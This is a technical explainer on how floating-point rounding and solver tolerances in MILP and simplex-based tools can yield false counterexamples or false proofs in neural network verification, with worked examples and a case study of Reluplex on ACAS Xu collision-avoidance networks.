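# Floating-point errors in constraint solvers and false results in neural network verification

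## What a neural network verifier proves and how computers round

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network has a desired property on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier, and when the property fails, it should return an input that violates it. Researchers took up the problem largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network mislabels even though they differ from an ordinary input by an amount no human would notice. Engineers who hope to use networks in aircraft or cars want to rule out such inputs.

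Most verifiers use floating point, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computer hardware. Each step can introduce a tiny error, and because the final verdict is either yes or no, a tiny error can reverse it.

### The question a verifier answers

Most networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every entry, though the last layer usually skips the ReLU. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. The exact methods below all use the fact that the network is a linear function once you fix which ReLUs are active.

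A classifier has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output. The standard query is about robustness, that is, whether any x′ within a distance ε of a given input x gets a different label. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel of an image, because "within ε" then becomes the linear inequalities xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε. The margin at x′ is the original label's output minus the largest output of any other label, and a violation is an x′ with a negative margin.

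Papers differ on whether a network is robust when two outputs tie. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) encodes a violation as a rival output that is strictly larger, so a tie counts as robust. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) requires the original label to score strictly higher than every other label. The difference hardly matters in real arithmetic. In rounded arithmetic, however, a slightly negative margin can come out as exactly zero, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out. The verdict then depends on how the verifier treats ties.

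Verifiers can prove properties other than robustness, and a simpler one makes a better worked example. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Their sum, s = x₁ + x₂, lies between −4 and 4. The network has two ReLUs, a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, −s), and its output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5. It is true because y equals −|s|, which is never below −4, but a verifier has to prove it without using that simplification.

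The solver's answers are easy to misread because the verifier gives it a description of a violation, which here is all the network's equations together with y ≤ −5. SAT (satisfiable) means that some input fits the description, so the property is false and the input is a counterexample. UNSAT means that no input fits, so the property holds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports results for aircraft networks in which UNSAT is therefore the good outcome. The field's annual competition follows the same convention, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its specifications as definitions of counterexamples.

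### Soundness, completeness and the two kinds of error

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound. Szász and colleagues note that an ordinary adversarial attack becomes a complete verifier if it reports "true" whenever it finds no violation, because it cannot find a violation where none exists. Such a verifier is not sound, because the attack can miss violations that do exist.

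The definitions vary between papers. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness, under which a solver must never return "unknown" and must return "violated" only when the property is violated. Bunel and colleagues sort algorithms into unsound, incomplete and complete. Their "unsound" category covers attacks, which can only show that some false properties are false. In everyday use, a "complete verifier" should settle every query given enough time. With a time limit, it settles only some of them, as Tjeng and colleagues say.

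Two kinds of wrong answer matter here. A false counterexample is a SAT answer whose input does not in fact violate the property. A false proof is an UNSAT or "robust" answer although a violating input exists, and it is a failure of soundness. When the property is true, a false counterexample is a failure of completeness. (A verifier can also return a bad input for a property that some other input really does violate, in which case the verdict is right and the evidence for it is worthless.)

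The phrase "false positive" is best avoided because it can mean different things. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses it for adversarial examples that an earlier verifier reported wrongly because of rounding. The paper also uses it for false alarms from methods whose estimates are too coarse to prove a true property, which involve no rounding error. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "verified" would misread both as cases where a verifier wrongly declared a property proven.

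Liu and colleagues describe every method in their survey as sound, but they list floating-point robustness among the topics they leave out. Their claim therefore applies to the algorithms in real-number arithmetic. A program that runs one of these algorithms in rounded arithmetic is not necessarily sound.

A false proof is a worse error than a false counterexample, partly because of what it permits and partly because it is so hard to notice. A reported counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but an UNSAT result, meaning that no counterexample exists, typically comes with no witness that anyone else could check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) start from this asymmetry in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. An UNSAT result also rests on far more computation, because every case in the search must end in a genuine contradiction, while SAT needs only one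 valid counterexample. For a single property across 41 networks, Katz and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million case splits.

The competition's rules rely on the same asymmetry. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation, and they run its input through the network themselves. This rerun is itself a floating-point computation, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the numerical details of the execution can change which side of the boundary an extremely close input falls on. The rerun is conclusive for inputs with a comfortable margin, but there is no comparably easy test for UNSAT answers. One way to detect a false proof without examining the verifier is to know a counterexample in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) does this with networks that contain planted counterexamples that the usual attacks should miss.

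### Four families of verifier

**Satisfiability-based verifiers** treat the query as a logical formula over real numbers. Reluplex, the best-known early one, extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs (LPs). Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable such that all the linear equations hold, although some variables may be outside their allowed bounds. It repairs these one at a time, rewriting the equations as needed (each rewriting is a "pivot"). It stops with SAT when every variable is in bounds, or with UNSAT when some variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to correct it. Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, let the pair temporarily break the rule output = max(0, input), and repair it in the same way. Reluplex splits the problem into an active case and an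 inactive case only when a pair keeps breaking the rule (five repairs, in their experiments). On the toy network, two cases suffice. If s ≥ 0, then b = 0 and y = −s ≥ −4, which contradicts y ≤ −5. The case s ≤ 0 is symmetric. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is why much of the design effort goes into avoiding splits.

**MILP-based verifiers** hand the query to a general solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. MIPVerify, the program of Tjeng and colleagues, is the standard example. If a ReLU's input could have either sign, MIPVerify adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For the toy network's first ReLU the constraints are

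a ≥ s, a ≥ 0, a ≤ 4δ, a ≤ s + 4(1 − δ).

The constraints force a = s when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. The 4s are bounds on s, and MIPVerify has to compute such bounds for every ReLU before writing the constraints. It starts with a quick method and uses linear programs where tighter bounds would help. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, that ReLU needs no δ. The encoding is exact only if δ is a whole number. At δ = ½ and s = 0, the constraints would allow a = 2, although the true ReLU gives 0. Practical solvers require δ to be a whole number only to within a small tolerance.

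**Bound propagation** does not use a solver. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. In the toy network a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so y lies between −8 and 0, which is too coarse to prove y > −5. The interval calculation allows a and b to both reach 4, although they depend on the same s and can never be positive together. CROWN and DeepPoly reduce this loss by using linear functions as bounds instead of constants. For s between −4 and 4, the ReLU a is at most (s + 4)/2, and b is at most (4 − s)/2. When these bounds are added, s cancels, so a + b ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4. This bound is exact and needs no case split, but the bounds are usually looser. On larger networks the slack builds up, and the method may return "unknown" for a property that is true. Its advantage is speed, and *Improved Branch and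 Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes such incomplete verifiers as scaling significantly better.

**Branch and bound** recovers completeness by splitting the problem when the bounds are inconclusive. The verifier either divides the input region or fixes a ReLU as active or inactive, then computes bounds for each part. It discards every part whose bound rules out a violation and splits the rest again. On the toy network, plain intervals succeed once you cut the input square into quarters, because each quarter gives y ≥ −4. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers also fit this scheme, so the families overlap. The current leader, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition. Its developers report in Ladner and colleagues that it combines CROWN-style bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, uses a MILP formulation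 for smaller networks, and runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) observes that branch and bound is sound as long as the bounds for each part are sound. But a single unsound bound can discard the region that contains the counterexample, and the search does not return to it.

### How computers round

A floating-point number has the form ±m × 2ᵉ. The significand m holds a fixed number of binary digits, and the exponent e places the point. The IEEE 754 standard defines the usual formats:

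| Format | Significant bits | Exponent bits | Gap just above 1 | Every whole number exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary64 (double) | 53 | 11 | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁵³ |
| binary32 (single) | 24 | 8 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2²⁴ |
| binary16 (half) | 11 | 5 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2¹¹ |

(Some papers give 52, 23 and 10 significand bits, because the leading 1 is implicit and the machine does not store it.)

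Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In binary64 the gap is 1 between 2⁵² and 2⁵³, and 2 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, where odd numbers cannot be represented. The hardware rounds the exact result of each basic operation to a representable number, by default the nearest. If two are equally near, it uses the one whose last binary digit is 0. In binary64 this rounding changes an ordinary number by at most one part in 2⁵³.

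The rounding error in a single operation is negligible, but it can dominate the result when large numbers cancel. Suppose a computer evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in binary64 from left to right. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between the neighbouring binary64 numbers 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. The tie rounds to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. If the terms are reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the large numbers cancel exactly before the 1 is added, and the result is 1.

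So floating-point addition is not associative, and the result depends on the format as well as the order of the operations. In binary32 the same thing happens at 2²⁴, where 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while binary64 has enough digits to give 1. Szász and colleagues use both sums as their basic illustrations. Smaller numbers can cause the same error because only their ratio matters. For example, 1 + 2⁻⁵³ − 1 also gives 0 in binary64.

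Each neuron computes a sum of this kind, often with hundreds of terms. The network's mathematical definition doesn't specify the order of addition, so the order depends on the software library and the hardware, and on parallel hardware it can even change from run to run. A verifier's claim may therefore be about the real-valued network, which is the mathematical function without rounding, or the deployed network, which is whatever a particular program computes on a particular machine. Most verifiers are designed to prove properties of the real-valued network. Szász and colleagues stress that even a verifier that does all its own work in exact arithmetic, and is entirely right about the real-valued network, may not establish what the deployed network does.

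General satisfiability solvers typically use exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed. They write that exact computation is usually at least ten times slower, and that a large network can require millions of pivots on fractions whose numerators and denominators may become very long. They added checks to keep the accumulated error small, but said that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

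Rounding inside the verifier could produce either kind of wrong answer. Suppose the smallest margin in the region is −10⁻⁹, but accumulated rounding turns the computed lower bound into +10⁻⁹. The verifier reports "robust", and the proof is false. Or suppose the smallest margin is +10⁻⁹, but the solver returns a point where the network's equations hold only approximately and the margin appears to be negative. Then the counterexample is false. LP and MILP solvers accept small constraint violations by design. Their developers have tolerated errors of this size for decades, mostly without harm, because a factory schedule that is off by a billionth is still usable.

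## How solver tolerances produce infeasible and non-optimal answers

A verifier can use a MILP solver to search for any point that satisfies the constraints describing a violation, or to minimise the margin, whose minimum the verifier then checks for sign. In exact arithmetic, both methods give the same verdict. But virtually all established solvers compute in floating point, as *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) observes, and small errors can add up until the solver wrongly reports that a solution is optimal or that a problem has no solution. With the first method, wrongly reporting that there is no solution amounts to a false proof that no violation exists.

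Solver developers describe most of the causes in their manuals. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and HiGHS is an open-source alternative.

### Presolve, scaling and pivots

A solver starts with presolve, which makes the problem smaller by fixing variables whose values are already determined, tightening bounds and using equations to eliminate variables. Eliminating a variable requires rounded arithmetic on the coefficients, and Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* warns that in rare cases the errors accumulate.

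Solvers may treat very small coefficients as zero. Gurobi does this for any constraint coefficient below 10⁻¹³, according to its page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, and the default cut-off in HiGHS's *List of options* is 10⁻⁹. In a verification problem, many of the coefficients are the network's weights, so the solver may be working on a slightly different network. Dropping a weight of 10⁻⁹ makes no practical difference if it multiplies a pixel between 0 and 1, but it can change the next neuron's input by up to 10⁻⁵ if it multiplies a neuron whose output can reach 10,000.

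Trained networks contain many tiny weights. Tjeng and colleagues noticed them in one classifier of handwritten digits and thought that removing them might reduce numerical problems. They set the smallest weights to zero (80% of the first layer's and 25% of the second's) and rescaled the rest. The solver then timed out on 3% of inputs, down from 16%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The sparse problem is also smaller, so better numerics may explain only part of the gain. The resulting proofs are about the sparse network, so anyone relying on them would have to deploy that network in place of the original.

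Solvers also scale the problem, multiplying rows and columns by constants so that the coefficients have similar sizes. Scaling would not affect the answer in exact arithmetic, but it can in practice. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear program of 975 constraints, deliberately scaled badly by multiplying or dividing each column by a random factor. With factors up to 1,000, the solver still found the optimum, −4497.28. With factors up to 10⁷, it reported the same optimum but warned that the solution violated the unscaled problem by 839,220. With factors up to 10⁸, it stopped after a hundredth of a second and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model".

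The company says that this is not a bug, because a fixed tolerance means something different once the units change. For a verifier, it would still be a serious failure. Verification problems are never unbounded, since the input region is bounded, so a verifier that received this message could reasonably treat it as UNSAT.

The simplex method then moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. To find the coordinates of a corner, the solver sets some variables to their bounds and solves a system of linear equations for the rest. It does this by factorising the matrix into two triangular ones, which involves dividing by selected entries, the pivots. A tiny pivot can wreck the answer. Take the equations

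10⁻²⁰u + v = 1 and u + v = 2,

whose solution is very close to u = v = 1. If the solver uses the first equation to eliminate u, it subtracts 10²⁰ times that equation from the other one and gets (1 − 10²⁰)v = 2 − 10²⁰. In binary64 both 1 − 10²⁰ and 2 − 10²⁰ round to −10²⁰, so v = 1. Putting v = 1 back into the first equation gives u = 0, which is completely wrong. Eliminating u with the equation u + v = 2 instead gives the right answer.

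Solvers therefore avoid relatively small pivots, but they accept some because the most accurate pivots tend to add nonzero entries to the factors, which slows the computation. In SCIP, another open-source solver, the minimum pivot threshold is 0.01 by default, so a pivot may be up to a hundred times smaller than the largest candidate. Solvers also save time by updating the old factorisation after each step, and errors build up until the solver computes a new one.

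The harm from these errors depends on the condition number, which measures how strongly a small change in the data can change the solution. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems* notes that even 0.1 has no exact binary form and is stored with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷, so some change in the data is unavoidable. A common rule of thumb estimates the solution's relative error by multiplying the relative rounding error, about 10⁻¹⁶, by the condition number. In the scaling experiment, the original problem had a condition number of 4 × 10⁷, which leaves about eight reliable digits. Rescaling by factors up to 1,000 raised it to 2 × 10¹⁷, which guarantees no reliable digits. The solver still found the right optimum, so the rule describes the worst case rather than the usual one.

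### What the solver accepts as a solution

Because of rounding, a computed corner rarely satisfies every constraint exactly, and a solver that insisted on exactness would reject nearly everything. So it accepts violations up to a fixed tolerance. It needs a tolerance for optimality too. At a corner, each variable that rests on its bound has a reduced cost, the rate at which the objective would change if the variable moved off that bound. When the solver is minimising and the variables rest on their lower bounds, the corner is optimal if no reduced cost is negative. In practice the solver also stops when some of them are slightly negative. These are the defaults:

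| Condition | Gurobi | HiGHS |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and bounds, in an LP | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Constraints and bounds, in a MILP | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Reduced costs | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Distance from a whole number | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Tightest permitted setting for constraints and whole numbers | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

(For MILPs, HiGHS ignores the LP settings and derives both from its whole-number tolerance, as HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality* explains.)

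Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, so they do not scale with the numbers in the problem. Gurobi tells users that they can typically ignore the tolerances if they choose sensible ranges for their variables and constraints. But for a variable between −10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ requires about sixteen correct digits, which is more than binary64 can provide. A modeller can reduce such a range by changing units, for example from dollars to millions of dollars, but a verifier works with whatever numbers training produced.

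Gurobi's manual uses the term "gray zone" for points that violate a constraint by less than the tolerance. The solver accepts such a point if it reaches one but does not search for them, so its answer can depend on the steps it takes. Gurobi's example is x + 10⁸y = −1 with x, y ≥ 0, which has no solution. If the solver sets y to 0, it gets x = −1 and reports that the problem is infeasible, but if it sets x to 0, it gets y = −10⁻⁸, which is within tolerance, and reports a solution. Turning presolve on or off can also change the answer, because a variable that presolve has fixed at its bound can no longer go past that bound, even within the tolerance.

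Small violations can also grow as they pass through a network. In another example, Gurobi warns against hiding a large coefficient in a chain of constraints that each multiply by 10. The six constraints in the chain act like a six-layer network that multiplies its input by a million. The input must be at least 0, but the solver accepts −10⁻⁶, and the output can then be −1. If the property requires the output never to be negative, this is a false counterexample. Rerunning the network on the returned input would not expose the error, because the output for −10⁻⁶ really is −1. The input is a millionth outside the allowed region, so checking a counterexample must include checking that its input is within that region.

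### The ReLU encoding and a false counterexample

The whole-number tolerance is more dangerous, because the ReLU encoding multiplies it by the bounds. For a ReLU with output y and an input x between L and U, where L is negative and U positive, the general form of the toy network's constraints (with z in place of δ) is

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ Uz, y ≤ x − L(1 − z), z ∈ {0, 1}.

As before, z = 0 forces y = 0, and z = 1 forces y = x.

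Now suppose the verifier has very loose bounds, L = −10⁶ and U = 10⁶, and that x = −5. The true output is 0. But Gurobi's default tolerance accepts z = 10⁻⁵ as 0, and with that z the constraints read

y ≥ −5, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 10, y ≤ 999,985.

So y can be anything from 0 to 10. All four inequalities hold exactly, and the solution's only error is that z is off by one part in a hundred thousand.

This is enough to produce a false counterexample on the toy network, whose output −a − b always stays above −5. When s = 4, a is 4 and b should be 0. But if the verifier uses bounds of ±10⁶ on s, setting z = 10⁻⁶ for the second ReLU allows b = 1. Both Gurobi and HiGHS would accept this z as a whole number, and the resulting output of −5 counts as a violation. Running the network on the same input gives −4, which shows that the counterexample is false. With the correct bounds of ±4, the constraints imply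 a + b ≤ 4 even when z is fractional, so the output cannot fall below −4 at any whole-number tolerance.

If the tolerance is τ, the encoded output can exceed the true one by up to Uτ when z is near 0 and by up to −Lτ when z is near 1. With τ = 10⁻⁵ and bounds of ±10, the error is at most 10⁻⁴. The tolerance can't make the output too small, because the constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 don't involve z. It also doesn't remove any true behaviour of the network, since every correct combination of x, y and z still satisfies the constraints. This tolerance alone can therefore cause false counterexamples but not false proofs.

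Operations researchers know this problem well from big-M constraints, their name for constraints like y ≤ Uz, with M as the large constant in place of U. Gurobi calls such constraints "a regular source of instability for optimization problems" and works through nearly the same example, in which a constant of 10⁶ lets a variable reach 9.999 when it should be 0, and a constant of 10³ reduces this to 0.01. Gurobi recommends that coefficients span no more than six orders of magnitude, but a bound of 10⁶ and a weight of 10⁻³ span nine. HiGHS's *Numerical considerations* also warns that large coefficients and bounds can require unrealistic accuracy, which the solver may fail to reach.

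A bound of 10⁶ is plausible if the verifier relies on interval arithmetic. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 outputs from the previous layer, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. If those outputs come from ReLUs whose inputs lie between −r and r, they lie between 0 and r, so the new neuron's interval runs from −5r to 5r. Nine such layers turn ±1 into roughly ±2 million, although the network's actual values may stay small.

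The encoding also affects the size of the error. According to Tjeng and colleagues, three earlier MILP verifiers used a single constant M, the larger of −L and U, in place of both. For a ReLU with L = −1,000 and U = 1, this raises the possible error near z = 0 from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Tjeng and colleagues kept L and U separate for speed. When they switched to the single constant on one digit classifier, the average time per input rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. Tight bounds are therefore one of the few measures that make a verifier both faster and more accurate.

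However, the bounds have to be correct, and MIPVerify computes some of them by solving linear programs in floating point. If a computed upper bound U is slightly below the true maximum, the constraints exclude inputs that the network can receive, and one of these may be a counterexample.

### A false proof from a slightly wrong minimum

Suppose the true minimum margin in the region is −10⁻⁷, so a counterexample exists, but the solver reports a minimum of +2 × 10⁻⁷. The error is 3 × 10⁻⁷, well within Gurobi's tolerances. That would be accurate enough for almost any other purpose, but the verifier checks only the sign of the reported minimum, so it wrongly declares the network robust.

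The optimality tolerance can produce this error. Suppose the solver has reached a corner with a margin of +2 × 10⁻⁷, where one variable has a reduced cost of −3 × 10⁻⁷ and could still increase by 1. That increase would lower the margin to −10⁻⁷. Gurobi's default allows reduced costs down to −10⁻⁶, so the solver stops and reports the corner as optimal. HiGHS's stricter default would reject this corner but accept one where three variables each have a reduced cost of −10⁻⁷ and can each increase by 1. A tolerance on reduced costs therefore does not by itself limit the error in the minimum, which also depends on how many variables could still move and how far.

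A MILP solver can also stop early. During the search it keeps the best solution found so far and a lower bound on the value of any solution. By default, HiGHS treats the problem as solved once the two are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, or within 0.01% in relative terms. It therefore stops if the best solution has a margin of +2 × 10⁻⁷ and the lower bound is −10⁻⁷. A verifier that uses the best solution's value then reports a false proof, since the true minimum could be negative. Checking the lower bound instead easily avoids this mistake, but the verifier is still not sound, because the lower bound is itself a rounded number.

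In the other form of the query, the verifier adds "margin ≤ 0" as a constraint and has the solver look for any solution. The tolerance of 10⁻⁶ then also admits points with a margin of +5 × 10⁻⁷, so the likely error is the opposite one, a false counterexample, which a rerun can catch.

Errors of this size matter only when the true minimum is very close to zero. This is probably rare for an arbitrary image and an arbitrary ε, but it happens in one common task, finding the smallest perturbation that changes a label. A verifier can do this by repeating the robustness query with different values of ε and narrowing down the threshold by binary search, as Tjeng and colleagues note. The minimum margin is zero at the threshold, so its sign is least reliable in the last few queries.

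### Branches that the solver wrongly discards

Errors can lie in the parts of the search that a solver discards, as well as in the numbers it reports. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes LP-based branch and bound as the backbone of today's most competitive solvers and examines how rounding affects its critical decisions. The paper takes nodes that a solver processed in floating point and re-evaluates them in exact arithmetic.

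At each subproblem, or node, the solver computes a bound by dropping the whole-number conditions and solving the resulting linear program, called the relaxation. If the solution gives some z a fractional value such as 0.4, the solver splits the node into one with z = 0 and one with z = 1. It discards, or prunes, a node if the relaxation has no solution. When searching for a negative margin, it also prunes a node if the relaxation's minimum is positive.

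Suppose the only counterexample has a margin of −10⁻⁷ and lies in a node whose relaxation has the same minimum, but the solver computes that minimum as +2 × 10⁻⁷ and prunes the node. It may then handle every other node correctly, find no violation, and return UNSAT. This gives the same false proof as before, but with no suspicious number in the output. Because the solver discarded the node, there is no point left to run through the network, and the log looks like that of a correct proof.

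A relaxation that the solver wrongly declares infeasible is worse, because the solver can then miss a violation of any size. The discarded node could contain a margin of −1. If the solver is minimising the margin, it will report the smallest value from the remaining nodes, which may be well above zero. A large reported margin is therefore good evidence against the small errors described in the previous section, where a minimum is off by a few tolerances, but not against a lost branch.

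The number of chances for such an error varies widely. Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and ε, and in nine of them the typical query needed no branching. Their largest search went through 185,500 nodes and solved a linear program at each.

Solvers have safeguards. By default, SCIP checks its linear program (LP) solutions for feasibility and solves the LP again if it detects numerical trouble. It also checks infeasibility proofs, which are multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. SCIP's ordinary checks catch large errors, but they also run in floating point. If the combined constraint is 0 ≥ 10⁻¹², rounding alone could account for the contradiction.

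### Why stricter tolerances are not a guarantee

Tightening the tolerances helps. At Gurobi's strictest whole-number setting, 10⁻⁹, the ReLU with bounds of ±10⁶ can be wrong by at most 0.001 instead of 10. But the solver takes longer to run, and Gurobi says this approach often has limited success against leaking big-M constraints. The company suggests the IntegralityFocus parameter instead, which makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly feasible after all whole-number variables are rounded. Gurobi doesn't promise that the solver will find them. Another option is to replace the big-M constraint with a logical one ("if z = 0, then y = 0"), which contains no large constant but often takes longer to solve.

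Tightening the tolerances also creates a new risk. If the feasibility tolerance is too low, "CPLEX may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible", according to IBM's *feasibility tolerance*, the manual page for its commercial solver. AIMMS, a company that makes modelling software, gives the same warning about Gurobi's whole-number tolerance in *Integrality*. A solver can only test a constraint by computing it, which introduces rounding errors. Near 10⁶, binary64 numbers are about 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so the combined error from twenty unlucky roundings can exceed a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, making the solver reject a point that satisfies the constraint. In a verifier, that point may be a real counterexample, so a user who tightens the tolerances to remove false counterexamples may get false proofs instead.

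Setting a tolerance to zero does not guarantee an exact answer. CPLEX allows a whole-number tolerance of zero, but according to IBM's *integrality tolerance*, rounding may still leave small deviations from whole numbers.

Some standard advice is wrong for verification. Gurobi lets users stop a search once the lower bound reaches a chosen value, and recommends including a small tolerance in that value because rounding could otherwise prevent the search from stopping. Under this advice, a verifier meant to stop at a margin of 0 might stop at −10⁻⁶ instead, and would then accept the margin of −10⁻⁷ as proof of robustness. A cautious verifier should instead require a bound somewhat above zero, though without a proven limit on the solver's error, nobody can say how far above is enough.

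Tighter tolerances are more useful for diagnosing numerical trouble than for fixing it. Gurobi says that a problem whose status changes from optimal to infeasible under a different algorithm or random seed usually has numerical trouble, and suggests tightening the tolerances to see whether the answers become consistent. It says this should not count as a solution. Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the answer is correct, since the same badly scaled constraints can cause the same error in both.

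A tolerance limits the violations that the solver measures at the point where it stops. It does not limit how far the reported minimum can be from the true one, and it does not apply to branches the solver has already discarded. To get a guaranteed lower bound, a verifier has to either compute one from a floating-point solver's output, in a separate step that accounts for rounding error, or use a solver that works in exact arithmetic.

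## Reluplex: false counterexamples on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The earliest well-documented false counterexamples came from Reluplex, a satisfiability-based verifier from 2017. Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes.

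Each network has five inputs (the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In a name such as 4_2, the first number stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

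The disputed answers concern Katz and colleagues' property 2, which holds if "clear of conflict" never gets the highest, and therefore worst, score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex checked this property on 36 of the networks and answered SAT on 35 and UNSAT on one. The developers considered the violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A false counterexample among the 35 therefore did no practical harm. On a more important property, it could have led engineers to retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it.

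### How Reluplex finds a counterexample

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network very similar to the toy network. It has one input, x, and two ReLUs, which receive p = x and q = −x and output a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q). The network's output is y = a + b. The query is to find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5 and at most 1.

Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. This satisfies all the equations, but y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. Now y = a + b fails, and raising a to 0.5 repairs it. That breaks the first ReLU, whose input p is still 0, so Reluplex raises p to 0.5 too. The equation p = x then forces x to 0.5, and q = −x forces q to −0.5. The second ReLU already has the right output, b = 0, so Reluplex stops and answers SAT with x = 0.5, without having to split into cases.

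Reluplex searched backwards from the required output to an input and never ran the network on x = 0.5. In exact arithmetic, it does not need to. It keeps the network's equations in a table called the tableau, which expresses some of the variables in terms of the others. A pivot swaps one variable from each group by solving an equation for the new variable and substituting the result into the other equations. This only scales and adds equations, so the tableau's solutions never change, and any solution describes a real run of the network.

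Rounding breaks this guarantee. Each pivot divides a row by one of its coefficients and rounds the results, and the next pivot starts from the rounded numbers. After thousands of pivots, the tableau represents a slightly different network.

### The safeguards and their gaps

Katz and colleagues knew this and chose floating point for speed. They compared Reluplex with four satisfiability solvers that use exact arithmetic, on eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The comparison doesn't show how much exact arithmetic slowed the other solvers, though, since they also had no special treatment of ReLUs. Gurobi, which computes in floating point, solved only three.

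Reluplex does its linear algebra in binary64, with a modified version of the open-source solver GLPK, and it has three safeguards. It tries to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers. It also measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots by putting the current values back into the original equations:

E = Σᵢ |αᵢ − Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ αⱼ|.

The α's are the current values, and the T's are the coefficients of the original tableau. The index i runs over the variables that the original equations define, and j runs over the rest. If E exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the tableau from the original one. Rebuilding also takes pivots, but usually far fewer than the search had made, so less error builds up. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

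These precautions are sensible but leave gaps. The solver can return an answer thousands of pivots after the last check. Even an error that passes the check may be too large, because E measures the error in individual equations, which later layers can multiply, as in Gurobi's chain of constraints. A point with E below 10⁻⁶ can therefore have an output quite different from the one the network computes for the same input.

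The check also covers only the current values, which matters more for UNSAT answers. Suppose an original row is u = 2v + 3w, with v and w between 0 and 1, and rounding changes it to u = 2v + 2.999w (a real error would be much smaller). E is zero if the current values are v = 1, w = 0 and u = 2. But Reluplex also derives bounds from the rows, and the rounded row gives u ≤ 4.999. If the query requires u ≥ 5, the solver finds a contradiction and discards the true solution v = w = 1.

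Reluplex relies heavily on such bounds. Katz and colleagues often found that once the search had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds settled the rest. Rebuilding the tableau restores the coefficients but doesn't by itself correct a bound the solver already derived from an inaccurate row.

### Rerunning a counterexample

Checking a reported counterexample to property 2 means confirming that its five inputs lie in the allowed region, running the network on them, and seeing whether "clear of conflict" gets the highest of the five scores. This check doesn't use the values that Reluplex assigned to the hidden neurons and outputs, so errors in those values cannot affect it.

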